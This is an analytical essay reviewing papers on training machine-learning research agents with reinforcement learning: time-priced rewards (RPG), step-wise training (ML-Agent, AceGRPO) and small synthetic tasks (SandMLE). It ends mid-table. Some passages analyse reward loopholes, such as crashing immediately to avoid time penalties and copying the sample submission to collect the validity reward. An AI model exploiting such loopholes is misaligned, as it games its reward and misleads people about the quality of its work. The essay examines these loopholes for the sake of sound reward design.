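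Yang and colleagues tested some ways to train the model with less compute. In one, they sampled programs from the model, kept the better half and fine-tuned on those. On the pizza task this gave a score of 0.59, compared with 0.60 before, and a different cutoff gave 0.62. The uncertainties on these scores were 0.08 to 0.14, so the differences mean little. They also tried several other methods that learn from a fixed set of programs, and none worked as well as running new programs throughout training.

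## Charging an agent for the time its experiments take

Yang and colleagues weighted their updates by duration because they didn't want a program's speed to affect what the policy learned. Tian and Yang do want it to, so they subtract a charge from the reward for every second a program runs. (Sherry Yang is an author of both papers.) Their method, reward-rate policy gradient or RPG, trains the policy to earn as much reward per unit of time as possible over a long series of attempts:

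$$\rho(\pi) = \lim_{n \to \infty} \frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_n]}{\mathbb{E}_\pi[\delta_1 + \delta_2 + \dots + \delta_n]}$$

Here $r_j$ is the reward for attempt $j$ and $\delta_j$ is its execution time.

### A price per second

A policy-gradient algorithm needs a reward for each attempt, and a ratio of two long sums doesn't provide one. RPG therefore uses the adjusted reward

$$\tilde{r} = r - \rho\,\delta$$

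where $\rho$ is an estimate of what a second could earn if the agent spent it well. Suppose $\rho$ is 0.01 per second. A program that scores 0.80 in 20 seconds is then worth 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60, and one that scores 0.90 in 60 seconds is worth 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. The faster program wins despite its lower score. At any price below 0.0025 per second, the slower one would win.

When an agent faces several tasks, subtracting $\rho\,\delta$ from each score picks the right action, while dividing each score by its time can pick the wrong one. In one of Tian and Yang's simulations, a slow action earns 1.80 in two units of time and a fast one earns 1.00 in one unit. The fast action has the higher rate, but the slow one earns an extra 0.80 for one extra unit of time, so it is the better choice whenever that unit would earn less than 0.80 on the other tasks.

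### Finding the price

The right price is the rate that the best policy achieves, and the agent can't identify the best policy without knowing the price. Dinkelbach's method, from 1967, gets around this by alternating between the two. It guesses a price, finds the best policy at that price, measures that policy's actual rate, and uses the result as the next price. With only the two programs above to choose from, it goes like this:

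| Price per second | Value of 0.80 in 20 s | Value of 0.90 in 60 s | Better program | Its rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.90 | Slow | 0.015 |
| 0.015 | 0.50 | 0.00 | Fast | 0.040 |
| 0.040 | 0.00 | −1.50 | Fast | 0.040 |

In the last row, the price equals the rate of the selected program, so the method stops. The best adjusted reward is then zero, which means no program earns more than 0.040 per second.

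The method is standard outside work on machine learning research agents. *Optimal Nudging* (2015) restates the result behind it, that the policy with the highest ratio of value to cost also maximizes value minus cost when cost is multiplied by the right constant. *Timely CPU Scheduling for Computation-intensive Status Updates* (2025) applies the same transformation to a scheduling problem.

Researchers have also studied actions that take a random amount of time in bandit problems, where a choice earns a reward but doesn't affect which situation comes next. In *Continuous Time Associative Bandit Problems*, György, Kocsis and colleagues aimed for the highest average reward per unit of time. Their algorithm estimates the optimal rate by comparing every possible policy, which is infeasible for an agent that writes programs because it has too many possible policies to list. Even 10 actions in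 each of four situations give 10,000 policies.

RPG instead estimates the price from past attempts. After each batch of 128 programs, it takes these steps:

1. It takes the accumulated reward and the logarithm of the accumulated time for each of 128 series of attempts.
2. It fits a joint bell-shaped distribution to these pairs. Earlier batches still count, but their weight shrinks to 30% with each new batch.
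3. It draws 1,000 imaginary batches from the fitted distribution and divides total reward by total time in each.
4. It uses the 95th percentile of these 1,000 rates as $\rho$.

The high percentile is meant to approximate the rate of the greedy policy, which always picks the action that looks best at the current charge for time. But averaging 128 draws in each imaginary batch removes most of the spread, so the estimate is probably only a little above the recent average.

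Tian and Yang prove that $\rho$ ends up near the optimal rate if every estimate is close enough to the greedy policy's rate. This condition is strict when durations vary a lot. If the slowest program takes 120 times as long as the fastest, a 1% error in the estimates is enough to push the guaranteed lower bound below zero. That is the worst case. In bandit simulations the method matched or beat György and colleagues' algorithm, though those simulations had far fewer actions than there are Kaggle programs. *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs* (2026) also warns that two earlier algorithms can fail when reward, like a Kaggle score, isn't proportional to time, because they estimate the rate with a sample average.

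### Why crashing early would pay

A program that crashes produces no score. If its reward before the time penalty were set to zero, its adjusted reward would be $-\rho\,\delta$, which is highest when the program crashes immediately. At 0.04 per second, a program that crashes after a tenth of a second would get −0.004, while the program that scores 0.90 in a minute would get −1.50.

Tian and Yang write that an immediate crash would beat every honest attempt. This is a little too strong, because good programs still score higher than a crash when $\rho$ is low. But when $\rho$ equals the policy's current reward rate, the adjusted rewards of honest attempts average zero, so crashing on the first line would be about as good as writing an average program and much easier to learn.

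Their remedy is to charge every failure for the full time limit, however soon it happened, plus a constant penalty:

$$\tilde{r}_{\text{failure}} = -10 - \rho\,\delta_{max}$$

With a limit of 600 seconds and a penalty of 0.01 per second, every failure gets a reward of −16. The worst possible valid program scores zero and uses all 600 seconds, for a reward of −6, so valid programs always do better than failures.

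The rule closes the loophole, but the reward no longer reflects how much time a failure used, because a crash after one second gets the same penalty as a program that hits the limit. The rule also discourages risky programs. If the 60-second program had a 5% chance of failing, its expected reward would drop by about 0.8, more than it would gain if its score rose from 0.10 to 0.90. The baseline also gets −10 for failures, so its reward discourages programs that might time out too.

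### Where zero is

Adding a constant to every reward doesn't affect ordinary policy-gradient training, because the constant cancels in the advantage, but it does affect an objective based on reward per second. This matters for tasks like the pizza competition, whose metric, AUC, gives 0.5 to pure guessing. A program that predicts the same probability for every request would earn 0.5, perhaps in one second. At that rate, each second subtracts 0.5 from the reward, so a model that scored 0.80 in 20 seconds would be worth −9.20. Taken literally, the objective would favor guessing as fast as possible.

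Tian and Yang use such metrics directly as the reward on 15 of their 22 tasks. Their policy evidently didn't learn to guess on every task, since it beat the baseline on average. The prompt instructs it to train a model, and it tended to do so from the start. Still, it would be safer to subtract the score of a constant prediction from the metric, so that guessing gets a reward of zero.

On the other seven tasks, lower scores are better and scores have no upper limit. For these tasks, the reward is the share of the human leaderboard that the submission beats, which lies between 0 and 1. This avoids the problem Yang and colleagues had with log loss, where a valid program could receive a lower reward than one that crashed.

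### A 19.2% gain at a fixed time budget

Tian and Yang trained Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, separately on each of the 22 MLE-bench Lite tasks. Each program could run for up to 10 minutes on two CPUs, or 20 minutes on four tasks with large datasets. They compared RPG with ordinary PPO, whose reward was the score alone.

Both RPG and the baseline try to improve on earlier programs. A buffer holds up to 1,280 past solutions, and the best 128 go into the next round of prompts. RPG ranks the solutions by adjusted reward, and the baseline ranks them by score. Both prompts tell the model to keep training efficient by using fewer rows or features, which gives the model some encouragement to write fast programs even in the baseline.

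For evaluation, Tian and Yang added up the execution time along each chain of successive improvements and compared average scores at equal total times. At the final budget, RPG was ahead by an average of 19.2% over three repetitions per task, after they dropped the tasks with the largest and smallest gains. Like Yang and colleagues' averages, this figure combines percentage changes on different metrics.

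Comparing the two policies at the same time budget favours RPG, because only RPG's reward takes time into account. If one policy's programs take five seconds and the other's take 13, the first gets 40 attempts in 200 seconds and the second gets 15. The extra attempts are a real advantage for anyone who pays by the hour. But a higher score at the same time budget doesn't show that RPG would still be ahead after the same number of attempts, or that the baseline wouldn't catch up later.

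In the example that Tian and Yang describe in most detail, the faster program also scored better. The task is to identify which horror author wrote a passage. The baseline trained 1,200 boosted trees on two kinds of features, which took 13 seconds and gave a log loss of 0.727. RPG's program fitted a logistic regression to word counts in five seconds and got 0.469, so it would be preferred even without a charge for time. The charge may have helped by steering a small model towards simple methods that it can implement well, but that would be a different benefit from trading score for speed.

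Tian and Yang compare only with a policy that ignores time, so the 19.2% could come from almost any reasonable time penalty. A baseline with a fixed penalty per unit of time, such as $r - 0.01\,\delta$, would have shown whether estimating $\rho$ matters. A baseline with a shorter time limit would also have been a good control.

The clock also covers only execution, leaving out the time the model takes to write up to 2,500 tokens per attempt and the time the system takes to update its parameters. For five-second programs, these steps could easily take longer than the experiment. If every attempt in the earlier example had a fixed overhead of more than 300 seconds, the program that scores 0.90 would have the higher rate.

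### An 85.7% larger margin on the speedrun

On the NanoGPT speedrun, RPG beat the target loss of 3.28 by a margin 85.7% larger than the baseline's, given the same time budget. This figure compares margins in loss, not training speed. For example, losses of 3.267 for RPG and 3.273 for the baseline would produce it, since the margins would be 0.013 and 0.007. The real difference in loss was probably small, because the baseline's reward gave no further credit below a loss of 3.25 and RPG's gave very little.

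Here the policy described a change to an existing script, and GPT-5.6 Terra, a much larger model, wrote the code. The buffer started with past human records. Each attempt ran on eight A100s for up to 25 minutes.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of penalizing time, because the baseline's reward already did so. For runs that reached the target, the baseline's reward fell by one point per second and rose by 20 points for every 0.001 of loss below 3.28. RPG used a different scale. Its main reward was the reduction in loss from a reference value of 10, with a bonus of 5 for reaching the target and a further bonus for going below it. For a run of 600 seconds, $\rho$ would be about 6.72 / 600 = 0.011 per second, which makes 0.001 of loss worth about nine seconds instead of 20. The two versions therefore differed both in how they traded loss against time and in how they set the time penalty.

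The experiment had only two repetitions, each with ten updates of 64 attempts. Ten small updates can't change a policy much, so some of the gain may come from which scripts the buffer kept. METR found that apparent speedrun improvements vanished in re-runs, which is another reason for caution. More repetitions would have taken a lot of compute, since one run of 640 attempts can take up to 2,130 GPU-hours.

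### Slow experiments that pay off later

Suppose an agent spends ten minutes checking its dataset for mislabelled examples. The check has no score of its own, but it raises the score of every later program from 0.80 to 0.85. If the agent loses 0.01 points of reward per second, the check subtracts 6 points, which the higher scores make up after 120 later programs. An algorithm could learn to run the check when enough work remains, but only if it credits the check with those later gains instead of judging each action by its own score.

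The general theory behind RPG can account for an action's effect on later situations, because it adds the value of the situation the action leads to. Tian and Yang's proofs cover only the bandit case, where actions have no such effect. Their Kaggle tests also provide little evidence about it, since every action has to be a complete program that produces a submission within the time limit.

A slow program with a promising idea gets a low adjusted reward, so the buffer may never supply it for a prompt again, even if the next revision could have made it ten times faster. Short training runs in neural architecture search similarly penalized networks that learn slowly but end up better.

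### Ignoring time or pricing it

Weighting by duration leaves the order of the programs alone, so a score of 0.90 still beats 0.80. A price deliberately changes the order.

An agent's reward should ignore how long its experiments take when only the final result counts and the agent has time to spare. In the standard MLE-bench setup, an agent has 24 hours and gets no credit for finishing a program in 20 seconds instead of 60. If it can't use the saved 40 seconds to improve its result, the correct time penalty is zero, and a policy trained with a higher penalty would give up accuracy without gaining anything.

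Charging an agent for time makes sense when it has a fixed budget and plenty of ideas to test, because time saved on one experiment can be used for another. It also makes sense when speed is part of the goal, as in the speedrun. The reward should then reflect what the user wants from the whole budget. RPG adds up the scores of all attempts, so three programs that score 0.80 in a minute earn 2.40 in total, while the single slower program earns 0.90. Someone who will submit only the best model would prefer the slower program, unless the three quick attempts build on one another.

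Reducing the training bill is a weaker reason to charge the agent for time. In the example run of 12,800 attempts, 20-second programs take 71 machine-hours and 60-second programs take 213, so the faster programs save just under $1,000 at the H100 price. But the agent will keep its preference for fast programs after training, when the people using it may have plenty of time.

Designers who deliberately penalize slow experiments still need to correct any accidental penalty. If the training system also collects fast programs first, the effective penalty for running time is larger than the one they chose. Tian and Yang's system seems to avoid this by running all 128 programs in a queue before each update, though it must then wait for the slowest.

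## Training on single steps instead of whole runs

Yang and colleagues kept trajectories short by having the agent write a complete program in one action, and half of their prompts contained an earlier program to improve. Step-wise training extends this to longer projects. Each episode starts from a stored intermediate state, such as a half-finished project with its code and past results. The agent takes one action, the system runs it and gives a reward, and the episode ends.

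A GRPO group of eight attempts with 20 steps each takes 8.7 machine-hours at 196 seconds per execution, while comparing eight versions of a single step takes 26 machine-minutes. Training on single steps reduces the minimum duration of the example run of 100 updates from four and a half days to about five and a half hours.

Training on single steps doesn't reduce the computing per decision, because training on 20 steps separately still takes 20 executions. But each execution now yields its own reward. Credit assignment is easier because all eight attempts start from the same state and differ only in one action, though that action can still be a long script with several changes.

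### Starting states from a stronger model

Liu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *ML-Agent*, used this approach to train Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Each task comes with a working script, and the agent can list files, read code, edit a script or run it. For a whole run, the objective is the expected sum of the rewards for each step:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{t} \mathbb{E}_{h_t \sim d_{\pi_\theta},\ a_t \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(h_t, a_t)\right]$$

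Here $d_{\pi_\theta}$ is the distribution of states that the policy itself reaches. Sampling from it requires running all the earlier steps, so Liu and colleagues replace it with a fixed distribution of states from another agent's trajectories:

$$J_{step}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim d_{expert},\ a \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(h, a)\right]$$

They give two reasons why this should be acceptable. Early in training, the policy often gets the action format wrong and wouldn't reach useful states by itself. Later, they argue, the states it can reach change only slightly from one update to the next. The second reason is a little weak, because an agent that learned a very different way of doing research would reach very different states.

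The "expert" was GPT-4o-mini, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote its code. To get varied trajectories, Liu and colleagues generated at least 100 ideas for each task, kept the ten least similar to the rest, and put one to three of them in each prompt. They collected 10,000 trajectories of up to 15 steps and 30 minutes each on nine quick tasks: four with images, three with tables, one with text and one with a graph.

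The policy first learned to imitate these trajectories, then trained with PPO on 10,000 states drawn from them, which is only 39 updates at 256 states per batch. The imitation stage was essential, because without it the trained agent made the initial scripts worse by an average of 6.2% on tasks it hadn't trained on.

Liu and colleagues put the cost at $214 for GPT-4o-mini, $79 for the imitation stage and $29 for reinforcement learning. The $214 covers only API calls, not running the experiments, which could take up to 5,000 machine-hours for 10,000 half-hour trajectories. Much of the execution therefore now happens before training starts, but the stored states can be used for more than one training run.

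### Errors, neutral steps and gains

In the original version of the paper, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{for an invalid action or an error} \\ 0.5 & \text{for a valid action that edits no code, or a resource failure} \\ \text{sigmoid}\left(\alpha\,(m_{t+1} - m_t)\right) & \text{for an edit that runs successfully} \end{cases}$$

where $m_t$ and $m_{t+1}$ are the scores before and after the edit, and

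$$\alpha = \frac{100}{m_{best} - m_{init}}$$

puts different metrics on one scale, from the initial script's score to the best human score. The sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-x})$, squeezes the result between 0 and 1. Running out of memory counts as a resource failure, so it gets the same 0.5 as listing the files.

The sigmoid levels off quickly. An edit that closes 1% of the distance to the best human score gets a reward of 0.73, one that closes 5% gets 0.993, and one that closes half gets almost exactly 1. The reward separates improvements from failures but barely distinguishes good improvements from great ones. A drop of 5% gets 0.007, about the same as a syntax error.

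The paper's revised version, which contains the results below, instead sets the reward to −1 for errors, 0 for neutral steps and a scaled gain for successful edits.

### ML-Agent's results

Liu and colleagues tested ML-Agent on three of the training tasks and ten new ones from MLE-bench, and measured the average percentage improvement over the initial script. ML-Agent reached 16.4%. The instruction-tuned version of the same 7B model reached 0.1% to 1.4%, depending on the agent program used with it. DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, reached 6.8% to 13.1%, and GPT-5 reached 18.1% to 21.0%.

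ML-Agent's lead over DeepSeek-R1 depends on two tasks, identifying whales and cleaning up scanned documents, which supply 59% of its total gain. On the other 11 tasks, its gain averages 8.0%, compared with 11.2% for DeepSeek-R1 in its best agent program. However, ML-Agent matched or beat DeepSeek-R1 on all five further tasks that Liu and colleagues tested separately.

They also trained the same fine-tuned model on whole trajectories for 39 updates. It gained 2.9% on the new tasks, compared with 15.9% when trained on single steps. This is good evidence that the model learns faster from single steps, but weaker evidence about how well each method would eventually perform, because whole-trajectory rewards are noisy and 39 updates is very few.

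Training on a wider variety of tasks also improved performance on new ones. The average gain on new tasks rose from nearly zero before reinforcement learning to about 3% with three training tasks, 6% with six and 16% with nine.

### Turning every execution into a starting state

ML-Agent's stored states stay the same throughout training. *AceGRPO* (2026) presents a method that keeps adding states from the policy's own work. (Siheng Chen is a corresponding author of both papers.)

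A state contains the task description, the current code and the history of past attempts. There are three types. In a draft state there is no code yet, in a debug state the last program failed, and in an improve state the last program worked. In the pizza example, the script that crashed on a missing column would become a debug state with its error message attached, and the version that scored 0.60 would become an improve state.

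Each GRPO update samples eight states and eight actions from each. All 64 executions also produce new states for the buffer, including the failures.

The reward uses the share of human competitors that a submission beats, $s$, and the same score for the solution it started from, $s_p$, which is zero for a draft:

$$R = (1-\alpha)\,s + \alpha \max\left(0,\ \frac{s - s_p}{1 - s_p + \epsilon}\right)$$

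Here $\alpha$ is 0.3 and is unrelated to ML-Agent's scaling factor, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. An invalid submission earns zero. The first term rewards a good score, and the second rewards closing part of the remaining distance to first place.

### Choosing which states to run

As the buffer grows, it fills with states from which the policy always succeeds or always fails, and these waste GRPO groups. AceGRPO therefore gives each state $h$ a learnability potential, based on the eight rewards from the last time it was used:

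$$P(h) = \text{standard deviation}(r) + \lambda\,(1 - \text{mean}(r))$$

with a cap on each term. New states get a default value. The sampler ranks the states of each type from 0 (highest potential) to 1 (lowest) and picks a state at update $t$ with probability

$$Q_t(h) = \frac{1}{Z_t}\,\left(1 - \text{rank}(h,t)\right)^{\rho(t)}\,C(h,t)$$

where $Z_t$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The exponent $\rho$ starts near zero, when all ranks are about equally likely, and rises to 5 or more. At 5, a state in the middle of the ranking has about 3% of the top state's weight. The cooling factor $C$ is zero for a state used very recently and recovers gradually, so the sampler doesn't keep returning to a few favorites.

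The formula for $P$ has a flaw. *AceGRPO* describes the second term as steering away from states where every attempt fails, but those states have a mean of zero, so they get the largest possible value of that term. With $\lambda = 0.5$, chosen for illustration:

| Eight rewards from the state | Standard deviation | Mean | Sum, as above | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fail | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
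| Four fail, four earn 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| One fails, seven earn 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| All earn 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0 |

The hopeless state in the first row ranks above the useful one in the third. A later version of the paper fixes this by multiplying the two terms. It also replaces the stages of $\rho$ with a smooth schedule. Both versions report the same medal rate after 200 updates, so it is unclear which sampler produced it.

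### AceGRPO's results and ablations

The policy was a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. It trained on 134 Kaggle-style competitions, none of them in MLE-bench, for 400 updates according to the main text or 520 according to a table of settings. Training took two days on 16 H200s, while 80 RTX 4090s (consumer graphics cards) ran the experiments. If there were 400 updates, the 25,600 executions used an average of at most nine minutes of RTX 4090 time each. The H200s alone would cost about $5,300 at the H100 price used earlier.

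With 12 hours per task and three attempts at each of the 22 MLE-bench Lite tasks, the trained model, Ace-30B, won medals in 51.5% of attempts, up from 27.3% before training. DeepSeek-V3.2 won medals in 39.4%, GPT-5.2 in 56.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 60.6%. All of Ace-30B's attempts ended with a valid submission, compared with 85% before training.

The medal counts only partly support *AceGRPO*'s description of this as sustained improvement over a long run, not just better first answers. Of 66 attempts, the untrained model won about 6 medals with its first valid submission and had 18 by the end. Ace-30B won 18 with its first and finished with 34. So 12 of the 16 extra medals were already there at the first valid submission, and the other four are a small sign of better iteration. Ace-30B also reached its first valid submission much sooner, after 3.7 steps on average instead of 18.5.

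The ablations stopped after 200 updates, when the full method had reached a medal rate of 37.3%, compared with 33.3% without the evolving buffer and 30.3% without the adaptive sampler. If each figure also comes from 66 attempts, the differences are about three and five medals. Neither difference is convincing, because the standard deviation of the main result was 8.6 points.

Changing $\alpha$ had a larger effect. With $\alpha = 0$, which rewards only the absolute score, the medal rate was 19.7%, below the untrained model's. With $\alpha = 0.6$, it was 29.5%.

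### The wrong first step

Suppose a word-count model for the pizza task scores 0.60, meaning it beats 60% of human competitors. The agent can tune it, which raises the score to 0.63, but further tuning will only raise it to 0.64. Or the agent can switch to a pretrained language model, which scores 0.57 with untuned settings and 0.70 after one more step of tuning.

| First step | Score now | Score after the next step | AceGRPO reward | Original ML-Agent reward |
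|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tune the word-count model | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.999 |
| Switch models | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.001 |

The last column uses these scores as the metric, with 0.60 as the initial score and 1.00 as the best human score. Both rewards are higher for tuning the word-count model than for switching, although switching leads to a better result. Under ML-Agent's original formula, even listing the files would earn more than switching. More training would only strengthen the agent's preference for tuning, because the reward accurately measures the immediate result.

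Using gains as rewards isn't the cause. Over a whole run, plain gains add up to the final score minus the initial one:

$$(m_1 - m_0) + (m_2 - m_1) = m_2 - m_0$$

If the first step got credit for both gains, switching would earn 0.10 and tuning 0.04. The error comes from ending the episode after one step. $J_{step}$ leaves out an action's effect on later states, because the next state comes from storage regardless of what the policy does.

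AceGRPO's buffer helps a little because the untuned language model becomes an improve state, which lets the policy practise tuning it. But the reward for tuning goes only to the tuning step. Crediting the switch to that model requires an estimate of the new state's value. Repeated runs onward from that state could provide the estimate, but they would bring back the long runs that step-wise training was meant to avoid.

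It is an open question how often good research requires a temporary drop in performance. Liu and colleagues publish part of one trajectory from the task of cleaning scanned documents. The agent changed the learning rate, then the number of epochs, then the optimizer, and reported an error of 0.0838, down from 0.0884. It planned to try batch sizes next. All four changes can lower the error immediately. A policy trained on immediate gains would be expected to work like this, though one trajectory is weak evidence.

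### Gains over a weak parent

With AceGRPO's reward, a program that scores 0.85 earns 0.84 if its parent scored 0.20, but only 0.67 if its parent scored 0.80. That looks like a serious distortion, since anyone can improve a bad script. GRPO removes most of it, because all eight attempts in a group share the same parent and only differences between them matter. Here are the advantages for four attempts:

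| Attempt's score | $\alpha = 0$ | $\alpha = 0.3$, parent 0.20 | $\alpha = 0.3$, parent 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | −1.71 | −1.71 | −1.63 |
| 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 1.10 |

The relative term has almost no effect when the parent is weak, but it distinguishes the attempt that made progress when the parent is strong, which may be why giving improvement some weight helped. The term also magnifies noise. If the parent scores 0.95, a lucky rise of 0.01 adds 0.06 to the term's contribution. *AceGRPO* suggests that sensitivity to the parent's score and to small noisy gains explains the worse result at $\alpha = 0.6$.

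PPO in ML-Agent has no such groups, so it relies on its second network to learn that weak scripts are easy to improve.

One benefit of the short horizon is that the agent has no reason to make its solution worse and then repair it, because each step earns only its own reward. AceGRPO's relative term never goes below zero, so an agent rewarded for the sum over a long run could collect extra reward this way.

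### Whose states, and whose actions

Zhou and colleagues object that imitation and asynchronous step-wise training are both "fundamentally off-policy". For asynchronous training, they mean that an older version of the policy produced the results used to train the current one.

AceGRPO's machines run experiments while the policy keeps changing, so the policy being trained can be newer than the one that chose the actions. Asynchronous training can cause this lag with whole trajectories too, but single steps need a smaller correction. If the current policy is 10% more likely than the older one to take each action, the correction weight is 1.1 for one step and 6.7 for 20.

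A separate mismatch is between the starting states used in training and the states the agent will meet in a full run, and waiting for each batch to finish wouldn't remove it. ML-Agent's policy is trained on states that GPT-4o-mini reached, so it may get little practice at recovering from mistakes that only a 7B model makes. AceGRPO's states come from earlier versions of the same policy, so they are much closer to what the agent will meet, but its sampler selects them by how much they can teach rather than by how often the agent will meet them.

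*AceGRPO* justifies single-step training mainly by execution time. A single step can take minutes to hours, and the paper calls training on full trajectories computationally intractable. It also argues that a buffer filled with the agent's own outputs keeps the training data close to what the agent can currently do. The argument about execution time is strong for real Kaggle datasets, but it depends on executions being slow. Zhou and colleagues made whole-trajectory training practical by shrinking the tasks.

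## Synthetic tasks with 50 to 200 training examples

Zhou and colleagues at Meta attribute slow execution mainly to the size of the datasets. Their method, SandMLE, uses a language model to write new machine learning tasks with very small datasets, in order to make GRPO on whole trajectories practical.

The 60 source competitions from MLE-bench contain an average of 4.09 million examples each, while most of the new tasks contain 120 to 150. This reduction cut the average execution time from 196.17 seconds to 14.31. The training run made 100 updates, each with 16 tasks and four attempts per task, for a total of 6,400 attempts, half as many as in the earlier example run.

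The number of examples fell about 30,000-fold, so most of the remaining 14 seconds probably goes to work that doesn't depend on the data, such as importing libraries and loading pretrained models. If execution time grows linearly with the number of examples, these averages imply 0.4 seconds per 10,000 examples. This estimate is crude because a few very large tables can dominate the average and training on an image takes far longer than training on a row of numbers. But it suggests that many of the tasks could have had thousands of examples and still run quickly.

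### Why not cut down the real datasets?

An alternative is to keep the real competitions and give the agent a small sample of each dataset. Zhou and colleagues argue that this would break the fixed test sets and make the human leaderboards meaningless. But SandMLE has no human leaderboard either. It sets its thresholds by running baseline models on the new data, which would also work on a sample of a real dataset. One could also shrink only the training data and keep the full test set.

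Their other reason is stronger. Sixty competitions are few for an agent that should handle new ones, and sampling doesn't create more. But they didn't train an agent on cut-down competitions for comparison, so their results don't show how much the synthetic tasks add.

### Four roles and a hidden rule

The language model plays four roles in turn. One published example starts from a competition to identify animals in photographs, with 196,157 training images and 23 classes.

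1. The Data Strategist ignores the subject of the competition and keeps its structure, which here is images in 23 classes of very uneven size. It proposes other settings with the same structure and chooses some kind of noise to make the task harder. In this case it chose road damage photographed from a moving vehicle, with motion blur. It then writes a specification that includes a hidden rule for the labels.
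2. The ML Developer writes a Python script that generates the data, labels it with the hidden rule, and trains baseline models to set the score thresholds for median, bronze, silver and gold.
3. The MLOps Engineer writes the program that grades submissions.
4. The Technical Writer describes the task in the style of the original competition, without giving away the answers.

The hidden rule has the form $l = f(z) + \epsilon$, where $l$ is the label, $z$ the features and $\epsilon$ noise. In the road task, the script draws 147 images and sets damage severity from the share of edge pixels and the contrast. The images come in sequences of up to five frames, and the blur grows with each frame until some minor damage counts as intact road.

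The prompt suggests using the score from always predicting the most common class as the median threshold, a linear model's score as bronze, and a random forest's score as silver. If 10% of the labels are noise, gold could be 0.90. A medal here therefore means beating a particular model rather than a share of human competitors.

Of 1,200 drafts, 1,119 had a data script that worked within five attempts, and 1,106 of those also got a working grader. A final check removed 194 drafts whose four thresholds were in the wrong order or whose gold threshold did not beat a file of random predictions. The remaining 912 were split into 848 training tasks and 64 validation tasks.

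This check is lenient because random predictions may still beat the lower thresholds. Macro-F1, the metric in the road task, averages the scores for each class, so rare classes count as much as common ones. With two equally common classes, always predicting the same one gives a macro-F1 of 0.33, while guessing at random gives about 0.5. If the median threshold comes from always predicting one class, random guessing will beat it.

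A task can also run correctly and still be useless for training. In *ML-AutoResearch*, Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026) generated 555 working tasks around real datasets and gave GPT-5 up to 256 attempts at each. The model never found a valid solution to 72 of them, and such tasks waste GRPO groups. Zhou and colleagues don't report success rates for individual tasks.

Among four models tested on 64 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 92.9% of its pairwise comparisons, DeepSeek-V3 39.9%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 35.6% and GPT-4o-mini 25.5%. Stronger models therefore do better on these tasks, but that doesn't show that the tasks need the same skills as real competitions.

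### Credit for each threshold

The reward for an attempt is

$$r = 0.1\,r_{format} + 0.3\,I_{valid} + 0.1\,I_{median} + 0.2\,I_{bronze} + 0.2\,I_{silver} + 0.1\,I_{gold}$$

where each $I$ is 1 if the final submission reaches that level and 0 otherwise, and $r_{format}$ is the share of steps in which the agent puts its reasoning between the required tags. Zhou and colleagues compared this with a sparse reward of $0.1\,r_{format} + 0.9\,I_{gold}$. For an agent that always uses the tags:

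| Final submission | Milestone reward | Sparse reward |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid or missing | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Valid, below the median threshold | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Median | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Bronze | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Silver | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Gold | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A valid but poor submission earns a reward of 0.4. An agent could get this by copying the sample submission, a file of random predictions that comes with every task. The 8B model evidently didn't learn to do so reliably, because its rate of valid submissions swung between 0.1 and 0.8 throughout training.

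If four attempts end with no submission, a poor submission, a bronze medal and a gold medal, their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, so the policy can learn from the difference between any two of them. By contrast, Yang and colleagues' reward gave failures −10, which made all the valid programs look nearly alike.

With the sparse reward, if none of the four attempts wins a gold medal, their rewards can differ only because of their use of tags. If one attempt leaves tags out of one step in 20, it earns 0.095 and the others earn 0.1. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, that attempt has an advantage of −1.73 and the others 0.58, so the policy is trained on tag use as strongly as it would be on machine learning. The milestone reward has the same problem when all four attempts reach the same level, but that should happen less often.

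### Three medals become five

Zhou and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3 and tested them on the 22 competitions of MLE-bench Lite, which they had kept out of the seed tasks. The agent ran in ReAct, a simple loop in which the model reasons, runs code and reads the output. The table converts the reported percentages into competitions with a medal:

| Model | Untrained | Imitation only | Sparse reward | Milestone reward | Imitation, then milestone reward |
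|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 14B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 30B | 3 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 6 |

The headline relative gains of 20.3% to 66.9% compare the milestone reward with imitation. The 20.3% gain is the 30B model going from five medals to six, and the 66.9% gain is the 8B model going from three medals (13.6%) to five (22.7%).

A difference of one medal could easily be chance. *MLExpert* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested several models three times each on the same 22 competitions. Its standard errors imply that a single run of one model typically varies by 0.6 to 2.1 medals in that paper's own agent program. Zhou and colleagues report one result per model. But all three sizes improved, from a total of 10 medals in 66 tries to 16, which makes pure luck less likely.

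The imitation baseline was weak because it used Claude Sonnet 4.5's trajectories on only the 60 seed competitions. When Du and colleagues fine-tuned a newer model on 636 trajectories from stronger models, its medal rate rose from 47.0% to 62.1%. Imitating good trajectories on the 848 synthetic tasks would have been a better control, since it would have separated the value of the tasks from that of reinforcement learning.

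With the sparse reward, every model won as many medals as it had before training. The sparse reward clearly didn't help, but the medal counts don't support Zhou and colleagues' description of this result as a significant regression. The experiment doesn't show which milestones matter, because it removed the credit for validity and for three thresholds at once.

### Agent programs the model didn't train with

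The 14B and 30B models also ran in AIDE and AIRA, another program that searches over many solutions. A second set of tests used 62 Kaggle tasks from *MLE-Dojo* (Qiang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025), with AIDE and MLE-Dojo's own program, MLE-Agent. The score in these tests is the percentage of human competitors that a submission beats.

| Test | Agent program | Model | Untrained | Trained with SandMLE |
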